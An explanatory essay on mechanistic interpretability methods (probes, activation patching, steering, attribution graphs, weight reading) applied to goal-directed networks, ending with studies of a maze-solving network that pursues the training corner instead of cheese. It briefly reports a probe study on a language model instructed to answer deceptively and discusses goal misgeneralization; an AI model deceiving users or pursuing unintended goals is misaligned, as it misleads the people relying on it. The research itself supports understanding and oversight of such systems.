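# How internal mechanisms explain goal-directed action in trained neural networks

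## What is being explained when a network chooses an action?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable coefficients, which a computer tunes until the function performs some task well. Many such networks act as if they were choosing means to an end. They push boxes onto targets in puzzle games, find checkmates, pick words that leave room for a later rhyme, and call a search tool before answering a question. The rules behind these choices come from the tuning, not from a programmer, and a reader can learn almost nothing about them from a list of the coefficients. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside trained networks for the causes of their behavior. They have not settled whether networks that act purposefully also plan, or whether anything inside them represents the goal.

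The small example in the grid below can illustrate most of the ideas. A network controls a marker (A) in column 2, row 3, counting from the top left. A key (K) lies two squares to the right of the marker, behind a wall (#) with a gap only in the top row.

```
. . . . .
. . # . .
. A # K .
. . # . .
. . # . .
```

At each step the network receives the grid as input and outputs a move: up, down, left or right. The marker goes up twice, right twice through the gap, and down twice onto the key. An explanation has to account for the first move, which goes up even though the key is to the right.

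### From the grid to a move

The coefficients are usually called weights. The network takes in the grid as a list of numbers that encode what each square holds. The first layer multiplies these numbers by its weights, sums the products, and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum, commonly one that replaces negative sums with zero. The next layer does the same to the results, using its own weights. Each number the layers compute is called an activation, and one run from input to output is called a forward pass. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with each input.

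The last layer outputs one score per move. The softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities, p(a) = e^(z_a) / Σ_b e^(z_b), so scores of 3 for up, 1 for right and 0 for left and down become about 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04. A small program outside the network then picks the most likely move or samples one according to these probabilities. The policy is the mapping from what the network observes to these probabilities, written π(a|s) for action a in situation s. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, use the same notation for a language model that navigates grids like this one in text form. A language model outputs probabilities for the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) point out in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that the sampling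 that turns these probabilities into coherent text is an addition to the function itself. A language model's action is a string of tokens, such as the name of a move or a call to a tool.

Networks of this kind learn in two main ways. In next-token training, the network receives a stretch of text and outputs probabilities for the token that follows. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually comes next, and each training step adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. Suppose a written walkthrough of the maze continues with "up". If the network gave "up" a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39; at 0.81, it would be 0.21. The loss doesn't depend on whether the walker in the text ever reached the key.

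In reinforcement learning, a network learns from reward instead of copying right answers. The network acts, the environment returns a number (say 1 for reaching the key and 0 otherwise), and training makes actions that led to more reward more probable. The reward for reaching the key arrives five moves after the first step up. To handle such delays, many methods estimate a value, V(s) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …], the expected sum of future rewards from situation s, where γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. In model-free reinforcement learning, the network learns without being given an explicit model of its environment to search. Developers commonly train language models on next-token prediction first and with reward afterwards.

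Neither kind of training determines the network's internal mechanisms, so we need separate terms for behaviour and for the mechanisms behind it. Goal-directed action selection is behaviour: choosing, among available actions, one that tends to bring about a certain outcome, and adjusting the choice when circumstances change. A plan is an internally represented sequence of future actions, or a represented future outcome, that influences the present action. A representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that later computation uses because it carries that information. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. On the grid, the vehicle might be a pattern of activations and the content "the key is in column 4". An activation that varies with the key's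 position simply because the input does, but that no later computation uses, is not a representation under this definition.

### Three explanations of the same move

One way to explain the step up is by the network's training. Steps like it preceded a reward on many earlier walks, so training made them more likely. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) treats this as the question of development, one of four that the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen asked about animals. The others concern mechanism, evolutionary history and function. For a machine, the function of a behaviour is its use to people, which explains why developers keep and copy it. A complete account of development can still leave out what causes the move now, since the same rewards could have produced very different internal mechanisms.

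Another explanation is that the marker went up because that is the way to the key. This explains the move by its purpose, and *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) gives the classic account of why such explanations work. When a chess computer is too complex to predict from its program, an opponent can best predict its move by working out which move would be most rational, given the goals of chess and the information the computer has. The same method predicts which way a mouse will run when it sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another. Neither prediction requires looking inside the system. Dennett claimed only that we can predict and explain the behaviour of such systems by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, not that they really have them.

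Attributing a purpose to a network can predict its actions without explaining them, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it, an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. An observer can also describe a purpose as specifically or as generally as they like. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse in a maze is after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. The marker's six moves fit "reach the key", "reach any small object" and "reach column 4, row 3" equally well.

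Arghal and colleagues removed the door from a grid, which left the key with no use. Their language model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. This behaviour could reflect a goal of collecting keys or only a tendency to drift towards them. Failure is just as ambiguous, because a system may have a goal but lack the ability to reach it.

The remaining explanation, the mechanistic one, cites the internal causes at work during the forward pass. *Mechanisms in Science* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015) gives a minimal definition of a mechanism for a phenomenon as parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for it. To explain the step up this way, we would have to name a part (perhaps a group of activations that rise when there is wall to the right), state its operation (it raises the score for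 up) and locate it in the flow of computation between the layers that register the grid and the layer that outputs the scores. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts a sandpile, whose mass does not depend on how the grains lie, with a mantle clock, whose parts cannot change places. A network is like the clock, because it would no longer take the marker to the key if its weights were shuffled among its connections.

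Researchers have some choice in what they count as a part of a network. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), on explainable AI, lists neurons, larger circuits of neurons and whole layers, and warns that single neurons are often poor units for human interpretation. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true division. They think the best division depends on what one wants to predict or control, much as biologists study cells, organs and organisms without asking which is the real level.

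Experiments can refute the explanation, so that freedom does not make it arbitrary. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes falsifiability part of the definition of the field. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the test as altering the supposed parts one at a time to see what each contributes to the phenomenon. If the wall-detecting activations cause the step up, silencing them should lower the probability of that step. If the probability stays at 0.81, the explanation is wrong, or at least incomplete, since some other part may do the same job.

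### Four mechanisms for one walk

Suppose the network trained on this single layout. At least four mechanisms could have produced its six moves.

The simplest mechanism is a fixed response to local cues. Three rules, tried in order, are enough to produce the moves up, up, right, right, down, down on the map: if there is a wall directly to the right, go up; otherwise, if there is a wall below or diagonally below right, go right; otherwise, go down. None of these rules depends on the key's position. We would expect a network that works this way to have activations that detect walls in particular neighbouring squares and feed almost directly into the move scores. Altering whatever registers the key's position should not change the moves.

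A network could instead store an estimate of how much reward follows each action in each square, and choose the action with the largest estimate. With γ = 0.9, the correct estimates at the start are 0.59 for up (0.9⁵, since the reward comes five moves later), 0.53 for right, which hits the wall and wastes a move, and 0.48 for left and for down. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard model-free way of learning such values. After a step from s to s′, the learner computes a prediction error, δ = R + γV(s′) − V(s), and adds a fraction of it to V(s). Over repeated walks, value spreads back from the key, one square at a time. We would expect such a network to have activations that track expected reward, but none that represent which moves come third or fifth.

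A network that builds a plan from predicted moves computes information about later moves during the forward pass. For example, while the marker is still in row 3, the network might predict that it will step right from the top of column 2. These predictions form a route, and the route's first step raises the score for up. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for planning: the system forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. We would therefore expect to find activations that carry information about later moves, signs that the network revises a route that runs into a wall, and a change in the marker's path when an experimenter alters those activations. The activations need not represent the destination separately, because training may have built it into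 the weights that produce the route.

A search guided by a represented goal does have that separate item. Some internal state stands for the outcome, the marker on the key's square. Other parts generate candidate moves, predict where they lead and compare the results with that state. The textbook version computes values afresh at each decision:

V*(s) = max_a [R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V*(s′)]

Here P describes where actions lead and R describes where the reward is. If an experimenter overwrote the goal state with another square, the same mechanism should move the marker to that square.

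The split between R and P suggests two tests: moving the key, which changes R, and opening the wall, which changes P. Psychologists have long used both kinds of change on animals in mazes. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* explains that these changes are informative because success requires more than trial-and-error adjustment, and failures can reveal the reuse of stored quantities. The table gives the expected result for each mechanism on the first attempt after each change, with the weights unchanged.

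| Mechanism | The key moves to column 2, row 5, two squares below the marker | The wall opens at column 3, row 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed response to local cues | Old route, past the key's former square | Straight through the opening, because the rule for wall diagonally below right happens to fit |
| Stored action values | Old route | Old route: the stored value of right is still 0.53, though its true value is now 0.9 |
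| Plan from predicted moves | Down, if route-building starts from the key's square in the input; otherwise a sound route to the old square | Right |
| Search guided by a represented goal | Down, if the goal state tracks the key rather than a fixed square | Right |

The local rules pass the wall test by luck, so there is reason to distrust any single success. Stored quantities can also reproduce some of the behaviour that planning produces. Russek and colleagues simulated an agent that stores, for each square, how much time it expects to spend later in every other square. This table M is the successor representation, and the agent combines it with a separately learned reward weight w for each square to compute the square's value: V(s) = Σ_s′ M(s,s′)w(s′). They let the agent explore a maze, then placed it repeatedly on a newly rewarded square. On the next trial its values already favoured the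 shortest path there, without any search. But when they put a barrier across a familiar route and let the agent learn of it only from the adjacent square, its values still led it up to the barrier, because M for the earlier squares still included expected time in the squares beyond. When an algorithm failed one of these tests, no choice of parameters made it pass.

If a network takes in the whole grid and has trained on thousands of layouts, its stored values could depend on the position of the key and the shape of the wall. It would then turn down or right as promptly as a planner, but without look-ahead (computing the present action from representations of later actions or their results). Bush and colleagues note that complicated learned heuristics might likewise account for what looks like planning in networks that play a box-pushing puzzle well. Behaviour can still rule out some explanations,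 which is why Williams and colleagues recommend studying edge cases and patterns of breakdown. But distinguishing a broadly trained value estimate from a plan requires evidence from inside the network.

We need that evidence to answer two questions. The first is which of these mechanisms, or which mixture of them, produced the move. The second is whether the network contains a state that represents the goal and that later computation uses, or whether the goal exists only in the history of training and in an observer's description of the walk. Answering one question doesn't answer the other, because a network could plan all six moves without a separate state for their destination, and another could represent the key's position exactly but use it only to look up a stored value.

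## How are the internal causes of an action found and tested?

Evidence about the causes of an action inside a network comes in four strengths. The weakest is that someone can decode a piece of information from the activations alone, such as that a wall stands between the marker and the key. Stronger evidence is that changing those activations changes the move. Stronger still is that the move changes in the specific way the hypothesis predicts, so that writing in "no wall" sends the marker to the right rather than just disrupting its movement. The strongest evidence is an explanation, based on the weights, of how the network would compute its move from any grid it might receive.

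Researchers developed many of the techniques on transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models. A transformer keeps a vector of activations for each position in its input. A position is a token in a text or, in some chess networks, a square on the board. Each layer takes these vectors as input and adds its output to them. The running sum is called the residual stream. Attention heads copy information from one position to another, in amounts that depend on the input. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are ordinary layers of neurons, process each position separately.

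### Reading information out of activations

A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train on the activations of an already trained network. Suppose we want to know whether the grid network's activations, while the marker is still in row 3, carry information about which way the marker will leave the top of column 2. We run the network on thousands of layouts, record a vector of activations g at the first step of each, and label it with the move the network later made from that square. The probe gives each class k a score l_k = w_k · g, the dot product of the activations with a learned vector w_k, and predicts the class with the highest score. With g = (2, −1, 0.5), a vector of (1, 0, 2) for "right" gives 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, and a vector of (0, 1, 1) for "left" gives −0.5, so the probe predicts "right".

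A probe may predict the later move well on new layouts even if the network has not computed that move. The grid contains all the information needed for the prediction, so a large enough probe could learn to solve the maze itself. To guard against this in their study of a box-pushing network, Bush and colleagues used probes with only 160 parameters and trained baseline probes on the raw observation for comparison. The probes on activations did far better than the baseline, which suggests that the network had already computed most of the prediction.

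The logit lens needs no training. It sends the residual stream from an intermediate layer ℓ straight to the output head, skipping the layers between: z^(ℓ) = W_U · N(h^(ℓ)), where h^(ℓ) is the residual stream, N is the network's final normalisation and W_U is the matrix that produces the output scores. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that, in the most common type of transformer, this amounts to setting the contributions of all later layers to zero. The lens therefore shows the action the network would choose if it stopped at layer ℓ. Later layers may overturn that choice, as Sandmann and colleagues found in many chess positions. When the lens doesn't show the answer, the result is also hard to interpret, because a middle layer may hold the answer in a form that the output head can't decode.

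A probe can also read information that the network contains but does not use, such as the key's column when the move depends only on the walls. Or it may detect something that is only correlated with its target. If the wall is always next to the key, a probe for the key can work by reading the wall's position. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a language model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future tokens, but the task requires no planning.

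Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, measured the gap between what probes can decode and what the network uses in small transformers that complete strings of nested brackets, such as ([{}]). To choose the right closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Probes could also read nesting depth from the residual stream, with a correlation of about 0.67 to the true depth on harder versions of the task. Removing the directions that the depth probe used didn't lower accuracy. Blocking one attention connection, from the closing position to the matching open bracket, lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for a random connection. The removal result didn't rule out a role for depth, however. Further interventions inside the attention layer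 indicated that the same directions help determine where the head attends, so the network probably does use depth.

A network may use only part of the signal that a probe detects. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for the truth of statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model instructed to answer deceptively. They split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few interpretable parts. Some features ranked high both in the probe and in their estimated influence on the model's answer, and removing these flipped up to 27% of its true/false answers. Removing features that ranked high only in the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. This comparison favored the shared features, because Tiwari and colleagues had selected them partly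 for their influence. When they chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the difference was much smaller, 12% against 8.5%.

A failed probe doesn't rule out a causal role for a part either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, changing the activations at the objects' positions flipped the answer, although probes recovered little of the count there. In the last layer, probes read the count accurately from those positions, but changing the activations no longer affected the answer.

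### Changing one activation at a time

Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations with the values they take on another input. The original grid can serve as the clean input, where up has a probability of 0.81 and log odds of ln(0.81/0.19) = 1.45. For the corrupted input, we open the wall at column 3, row 3, and suppose that the probability of up falls to 0.10, which gives log odds of −2.20.

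We save the activations from the corrupted run. Then we run the clean grid again, but at one layer we replace the activations for the wall's square with the saved ones, and the later layers compute as usual. If the log odds of up drop by 2.00, to −0.55, the new probability is p = 1/(1 + e^0.55) = 0.37. The patch then accounts for 2.00/3.65, or 55%, of the difference in log odds between the two runs. Patching a corner square instead might lower the log odds by only 0.05, which would leave the probability at 0.80.

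Log odds are a better measure here than probabilities, which change little near 0 and 1. If a patch lowers the score for "up" by 2 without changing the other scores, the log odds of "up" fall by exactly 2, whatever their starting value. But if the probability of "up" starts at 0.99, it falls only to 0.93, a change that someone looking at probabilities might dismiss.

The choice of corrupted input limits what patching can find, because only activations that differ between the two runs can have an effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version locates the parts that register the language. Opening the wall in the grid leaves the key in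 place, so our experiment would miss a representation of the key's position even if the move depended on it. To isolate sophisticated computation, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, used only small changes to a position that strongly affected their network's move but hardly affected a weaker network.

The direction of the patch also matters. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run, as we did, and tests whether the behaviour depends on the original activations. Denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run and tests whether they are enough to restore the behaviour. For example, the score for up might rise only when one detector responds to the wall and another responds to the key behind it, and the corrupted grid might have neither object. Noising either detector would then lower the score, but denoising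 only one would restore nothing, because the other would still have its corrupted value. If either detector were enough by itself, noising one would have no effect and denoising one would restore the move.

If changing an activation leaves the output unchanged, another part of the network may be doing the same job. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup attention heads that take over when an experimenter disables another head. In one study, these made up for about 70% of the lost effect. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to these techniques for non-experts, instead says that an unchanged output means the network encoded the relevant information elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda also recommend path patching, which passes the changed activation to a single later component and so separates direct influence from indirect influence through other parts.

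Ablation needs no second input. The experimenter sets an activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and observes how the network's performance suffers. This quickly finds parts that matter but reveals little about what they do, because it removes everything the activation carried. Zero may also be a value that the activation rarely takes, in which case later layers can fail simply because their input is unusual. The experimenter therefore needs to compare any drop in performance with a baseline, such as the drop from removing the same number of random parts. Removing less information at a time also helps. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) erased only what certain groups of activations in a box-pushing network had stored from the previous time step, and let the network recompute the rest from its current observation.

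Patching or ablating parts one at a time can miss how they work together. Suppose two parts have activations a and b, and b depends on a through b = ma + c. Patching a moves the pair along that line, while patching b leaves a at its original value a₀. The term (a − a₀)(b − ma − c) is zero in every state that either experiment reaches. Adding it to any formula for how the two parts affect the output therefore gives a new formula that fits the data equally well but makes different predictions for changing both parts together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) generalises this argument to more parts. If the possible formulas are polynomials up to the third degree and the connections are linear, single patches leave untested 30% of the dimensions of the space of possible formulas for two parts, and 71% for five.

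Researchers can fix this by changing both parts in the same run. Kadu and colleagues did so for two groups of attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Other researchers had already mapped the circuit it uses to choose between names. In the median run, changing an upstream head altered a downstream head's effect by only 2.6% of that effect's typical size, so patching one head at a time had given nearly correct results for that connection.

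### Steering and the predicted change

Steering adds a vector to the activations instead of copying them from another run. A common way to get the vector is to average the activations over many grids with the key above the marker, then subtract the average over many grids with the key below it: v = mean(g | key above) − mean(g | key below). In a new run we replace g with g + αv, where α sets the strength, and check whether the marker heads up more often. Bush and colleagues instead added their probe's class vectors w_k, and compared the results with those from random vectors of similar length, since any large disturbance can change a move.

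Successful steering shows that later layers respond to this direction, but not that the direction normally causes the move. The vector v contains every average difference in activations between the two sets of grids, and the marker mostly goes up when the key is above it. So v may consist largely of activations just before the output that raise the score for up. Adding them would send the marker up regardless of how the network normally selects a move.

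An intervention can also create a state that no input produces. Suppose an activation x is 1 on grids with a wall to the right and −1 on grids without one. Of x and a second activation, y, later layers read only y, which is 0 on every grid. The direction (1, 1) perfectly separates the two kinds of grid. If we patch only the component along that direction, from a grid without the wall into one with it, (x, y) changes from (1, 0) to (0, −1). The move may now change because y is −1, which never happens in normal operation. Kadu and colleagues cite earlier work on such dormant pathways.

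To show that the network ordinarily relies on a state, we need evidence that the state varies with real inputs as the hypothesis requires, and that removing it damages behaviour on unaltered inputs. A direction that lets us read information from a network may also give us little control over its behaviour. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen3 14B, an open model from Alibaba, linear directions often revealed the broader category a term belongs to, but only weakly controlled the words the model predicted.

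An intervention is stronger evidence when we predict in advance which new action it will produce. For example, overwriting a goal state should turn the marker towards the new square. A drop in the probability of moving up isn't enough, because damage to a wall detector could also cause that. We can also predict later steps. The marker should stop at the new square and go around a wall if we put one in the way. Few rival explanations would fit all of these results.

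### Sparse features and attribution graphs

Probing and steering require a guess about what to look for. Attribution graphs help researchers find candidate causes they hadn't thought of. Single neurons are a poor starting point because, in language models, they typically respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates an MLP using many units, very few of which are active at once. It computes z = f(W_enc h + b_enc) from the MLP's input h, where f is a non-linear function, and reconstructs the MLP's output as W_dec z + b_dec. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. People label the features by looking at the texts that activate them most and the tokens they make more likely.

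Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all the MLPs of a language model with features of this kind, each of which can write to every later layer. For an 18-layer model, the replacement gave the same most likely next token as the original in about half of the cases they tested. To study a single prompt, they add the reconstruction errors back in and hold the attention patterns at their original values, which makes the outputs match exactly. The direct influence of feature s on a later feature t is then A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t}, where a_s is the activation of s and w_{s→t} is the strength of the linear connection. A feature with an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 2. An attribution graph maps these contributions from the prompt to the output. Since the full graph is too large to inspect, an algorithm prunes it to about a tenth of its nodes,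 losing about 20% of the behaviour it explains.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". To test this in the original model, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", as expected if it first identifies the state and then its capital. Suppression alone would have shown only that the answer depended on the Texas features. The graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two steps.

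A replacement model can give the same output as the original by different means. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew with every further layer. Fixing the attention patterns also hides part of the computation. For example, after a passage about Aunt Sally, a model will complete a later "Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came just before it. If a model's choice of action depends on where it attends, its graph may likewise leave out why it attended there.

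The follow-up experiments also depend partly on the graph, because the procedure holds some layers at their altered values, which guarantees that direct effects within those layers agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. They got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. According to Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, several groups have since re-implemented the method, and a public library supports open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Researchers outside Anthropic can therefore run such experiments themselves.

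### Reading the weights

Probing and patching results hold for the inputs tested, whereas the weights are the same for every input. If the weight from a wall detector to the score for up is 2, raising the detector's activation by 1 adds 2 to that score on any grid. Where no non-linear step separates two layers, multiplying their weight matrices gives their combined effect. Taufeeque and colleagues simplified the first layers of their box-pushing network this way, and in its later layers they found weights that extend a stored route one square at a time. Because these weights apply everywhere on the board, they explain how the network can build routes on untested layouts.

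Weights are much harder to interpret in large language models. Ameisen and colleagues calculated the direct connection between two transcoder features as the dot product of the vector one writes and the vector the other reads. Many of the strongest connections were between features that are never active together, so those connections never affect the output. To filter them out, the researchers weighted each connection by how strongly the two features are active on the same inputs, which makes the result depend on a sample of inputs again. On a narrow task, adding two-digit numbers, most connections made sense. For example, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promoted answers ending in 5. Even a weight that is easy to interpret explains an action only if the activations it connects occur when the network acts, and checking this takes the same recordings and interventions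 as before.

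## Can a network's goal be located inside it and changed?

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues believed they were the first to pinpoint a representation of a goal inside a trained network that selects actions. Their network moves a mouse through a maze that contains a piece of cheese. It receives a 64×64-pixel picture of the maze and outputs probabilities for moving in each of four directions and for staying put. Most of its layers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters at every location in the picture. The activations from one filter form a map of the maze, called a channel.

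Langosco and colleagues had trained the network with model-free reinforcement learning on 100,000 generated mazes. The mouse always started at the bottom left and earned a reward only when it reached the cheese. In every training maze, the cheese lay somewhere in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right.

### A mouse with two destinations

When the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes walks past it towards the top-right corner. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a network still acts competently outside its training conditions but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. The mouse that misses the cheese still finds its way through an unfamiliar maze. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) credits Hubinger with proposing in 2019 that a navigation task could produce this failure if a location stood in for the real goal.

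The usual explanation is that two goals earned the same reward in training, so training could not favour one over the other. This fits a related network that was trained with the cheese always in the corner square. It learned to go to the corner and never goes out of its way for cheese. The explanation fits the 5×5 network less well, because a mouse that simply walked to the corner would often have missed the cheese. This network seems to have learned both tendencies, although only one reliably earned the reward.

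To find out when the mouse goes to the cheese and when it goes to the corner, Mini and colleagues ran the network on about 5,200 mazes with a decision square, where the routes to the two split. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A logistic regression on three distances predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of held-out mazes. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was farther from the corner in a straight line, or farther from the decision square, measured either in steps or in a straight line.

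Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursues different goals in different contexts, and that seeing the cheese close by triggers the pursuit of cheese. If only the length of the walk mattered, straight-line distance would not affect the mouse's choice. The evidence for the second conclusion is thin. The regression is still right 81.7% of the time without the straight-line distance from the cheese to the decision square, and in a few sister networks this distance had no effect or the opposite one. Leaving out the distance from the cheese to the corner lowers accuracy much more, to 75.9%. That distance also measures how much a maze differs from the training mazes.

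### Eleven channels and one edited activation

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 map, for a total of 32,768 activations. When the researchers moved the cheese, high values in eleven of these maps followed it.

To test whether the rest of the network uses these maps, the researchers used a form of activation patching, replacing all eleven with the maps from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the swap should redirect the mouse when the cheese is elsewhere in the other maze and change nothing when it is in the same place, even if the walls differ. Across 200 mazes, the most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese positions differed and in 11% when they matched. The changes in the matched cases suggest that the channels also carry other information.

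The contrast was weaker over whole mazes. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, action probabilities shifted by 1.26% with maps from random mazes and by 0.88% with maps that had the cheese in the same place. Eleven randomly chosen other channels gave shifts of about 0.5% to 0.6% with either kind of map. This result gives the hypothesis little support but doesn't refute it, because an average over all squares can hide a large change at the few squares where the route forks.

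In the best-known experiment, the researchers chose a part of the maze, set the single corresponding activation in channel 55 to +5.5, and let the later layers compute as usual. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and walked to the chosen part of the maze.

To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese and targeted each square in turn. Their score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the shortest path to the target:

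P = (π(a₀|s₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · … · π(a_{t−1}|s_{t−1}))^(1/t)

In 13×13 mazes, the score averaged 0.647 with the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 with a smaller edit to all eleven channels. The score doesn't measure how often the mouse arrives. If every step on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.695, the mouse would follow the path without a wrong move only 2.6% of the time (0.695¹⁰), though it could still arrive after a detour.

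The edits work less well the further a target lies from the route between the start and the top-right corner. The researchers guessed, without running the statistics, that in the largest mazes they could send the mouse to the top-left corner about half the time and to the bottom-right corner about 14% of the time. When they copied in maps from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right instead. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the cheese must also influence the move through parts of the network that the researchers had not found.

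### Vectors for the cheese and the corner

The same team also steered the network with differences between activations. To make a "cheese vector", they recorded the activations at the halfway layer with the mouse at the start, once with the cheese in the maze and once without, and subtracted the second set from the first. They then subtracted this vector from the activations at every later step. In 100 mazes, this greatly reduced the probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Using random numbers of similar size instead made its movements incoherent. Adding the cheese vector had no effect.

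Turner, who supervised the project, found a second vector by comparing a maze with a copy in which an extra corridor led to the top-right corner. Adding this vector drew the mouse to the corner, even in mazes where it normally stopped short in a dead end. Subtracting it did nothing, and Turner could not explain why the top-right vector worked only when added and the cheese vector only when subtracted. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector in the same run produced both effects. At twenty times the normal strength, the top-right vector pushed the mouse down and to the left instead.

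The vectors seem to depend on position in the picture. A cheese vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. A top-right vector often transfers between mazes, but one from a small maze sent the mouse to the middle of a large maze. Small mazes fill only part of the picture, so the vector probably represents the place in the picture where the small maze's corner was, rather than corners in general.

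### Where the wrong turn comes from

A later analysis of the same network examined its last convolutional layer, just before the layers that score the moves. It began with two mazes that differ by one wall, which makes the path to the cheese start upwards in one and to the right in the other. The analysis found that several channels represent directions. High total activation in channel 121 goes with moving up, and high total activation in channel 73 goes with moving right.

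When the mouse was on a decision square, the cheese was in its usual region and the total in channel 73 was high, the cheese lay to the right in 98% of mazes, and the mouse went right. When the total was high but the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went right 98% of the time, although the path to the cheese led right in only 33% of mazes. In the other mazes, the high total indicated the direction of the corner.

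Silencing channel 121 in 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner raised the share in which the mouse found it from 40% to 52%. This confirms that the channel pushes the mouse up, but it doesn't explain why the channel is active in the wrong mazes, since weakening any upward push should help when the cheese is at the bottom. The halfway maps still mark the cheese correctly in such mazes, but the direction channels often follow the top-right corner anyway, so the error probably arises between the two.

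The analysis ended with a guess that the network first learned to go to the corner, then learned about cheese, and never fully lost the first habit. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found something similar in a controlled setting. They trained maze agents to reach an object of a certain shape and colour, such as a red cross, and then trained many of them on a different object. Afterwards they placed each agent in mazes with two objects and counted how often it reached each one first.

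The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score per object predicted the more frequent choice for 89.7% of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first stage survived the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, such as the same shape, the agents favoured it more strongly and gave little weight to the second goal's new features. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change the final preferences substantially. Brown and Young predict these preferences with a small model that simulates the training history. The model does not take its variables from the agents' activations, so it can predict a choice without locating the preference inside the network.

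### Does the channel hold a belief or a desire?

When the maze results first appeared online, a reader asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation to seek cheese. It might simply encode where the cheese is. That would make it a belief, which represents how things are, rather than a desire, which represents what to bring about. Editing the channel may then have misled the mouse about the cheese's location without changing its goal.

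Much of the team's own evidence fits this objection. Subtracting the cheese vector often had exactly the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. Adding the vector did nothing, as expected if the network already registers the cheese fully. Mini and colleagues conclude in an appendix that the subtraction probably removes the ability to see cheese at a particular location. In a few mazes, however, the mouse behaved differently when they subtracted the vector than when they removed the cheese.

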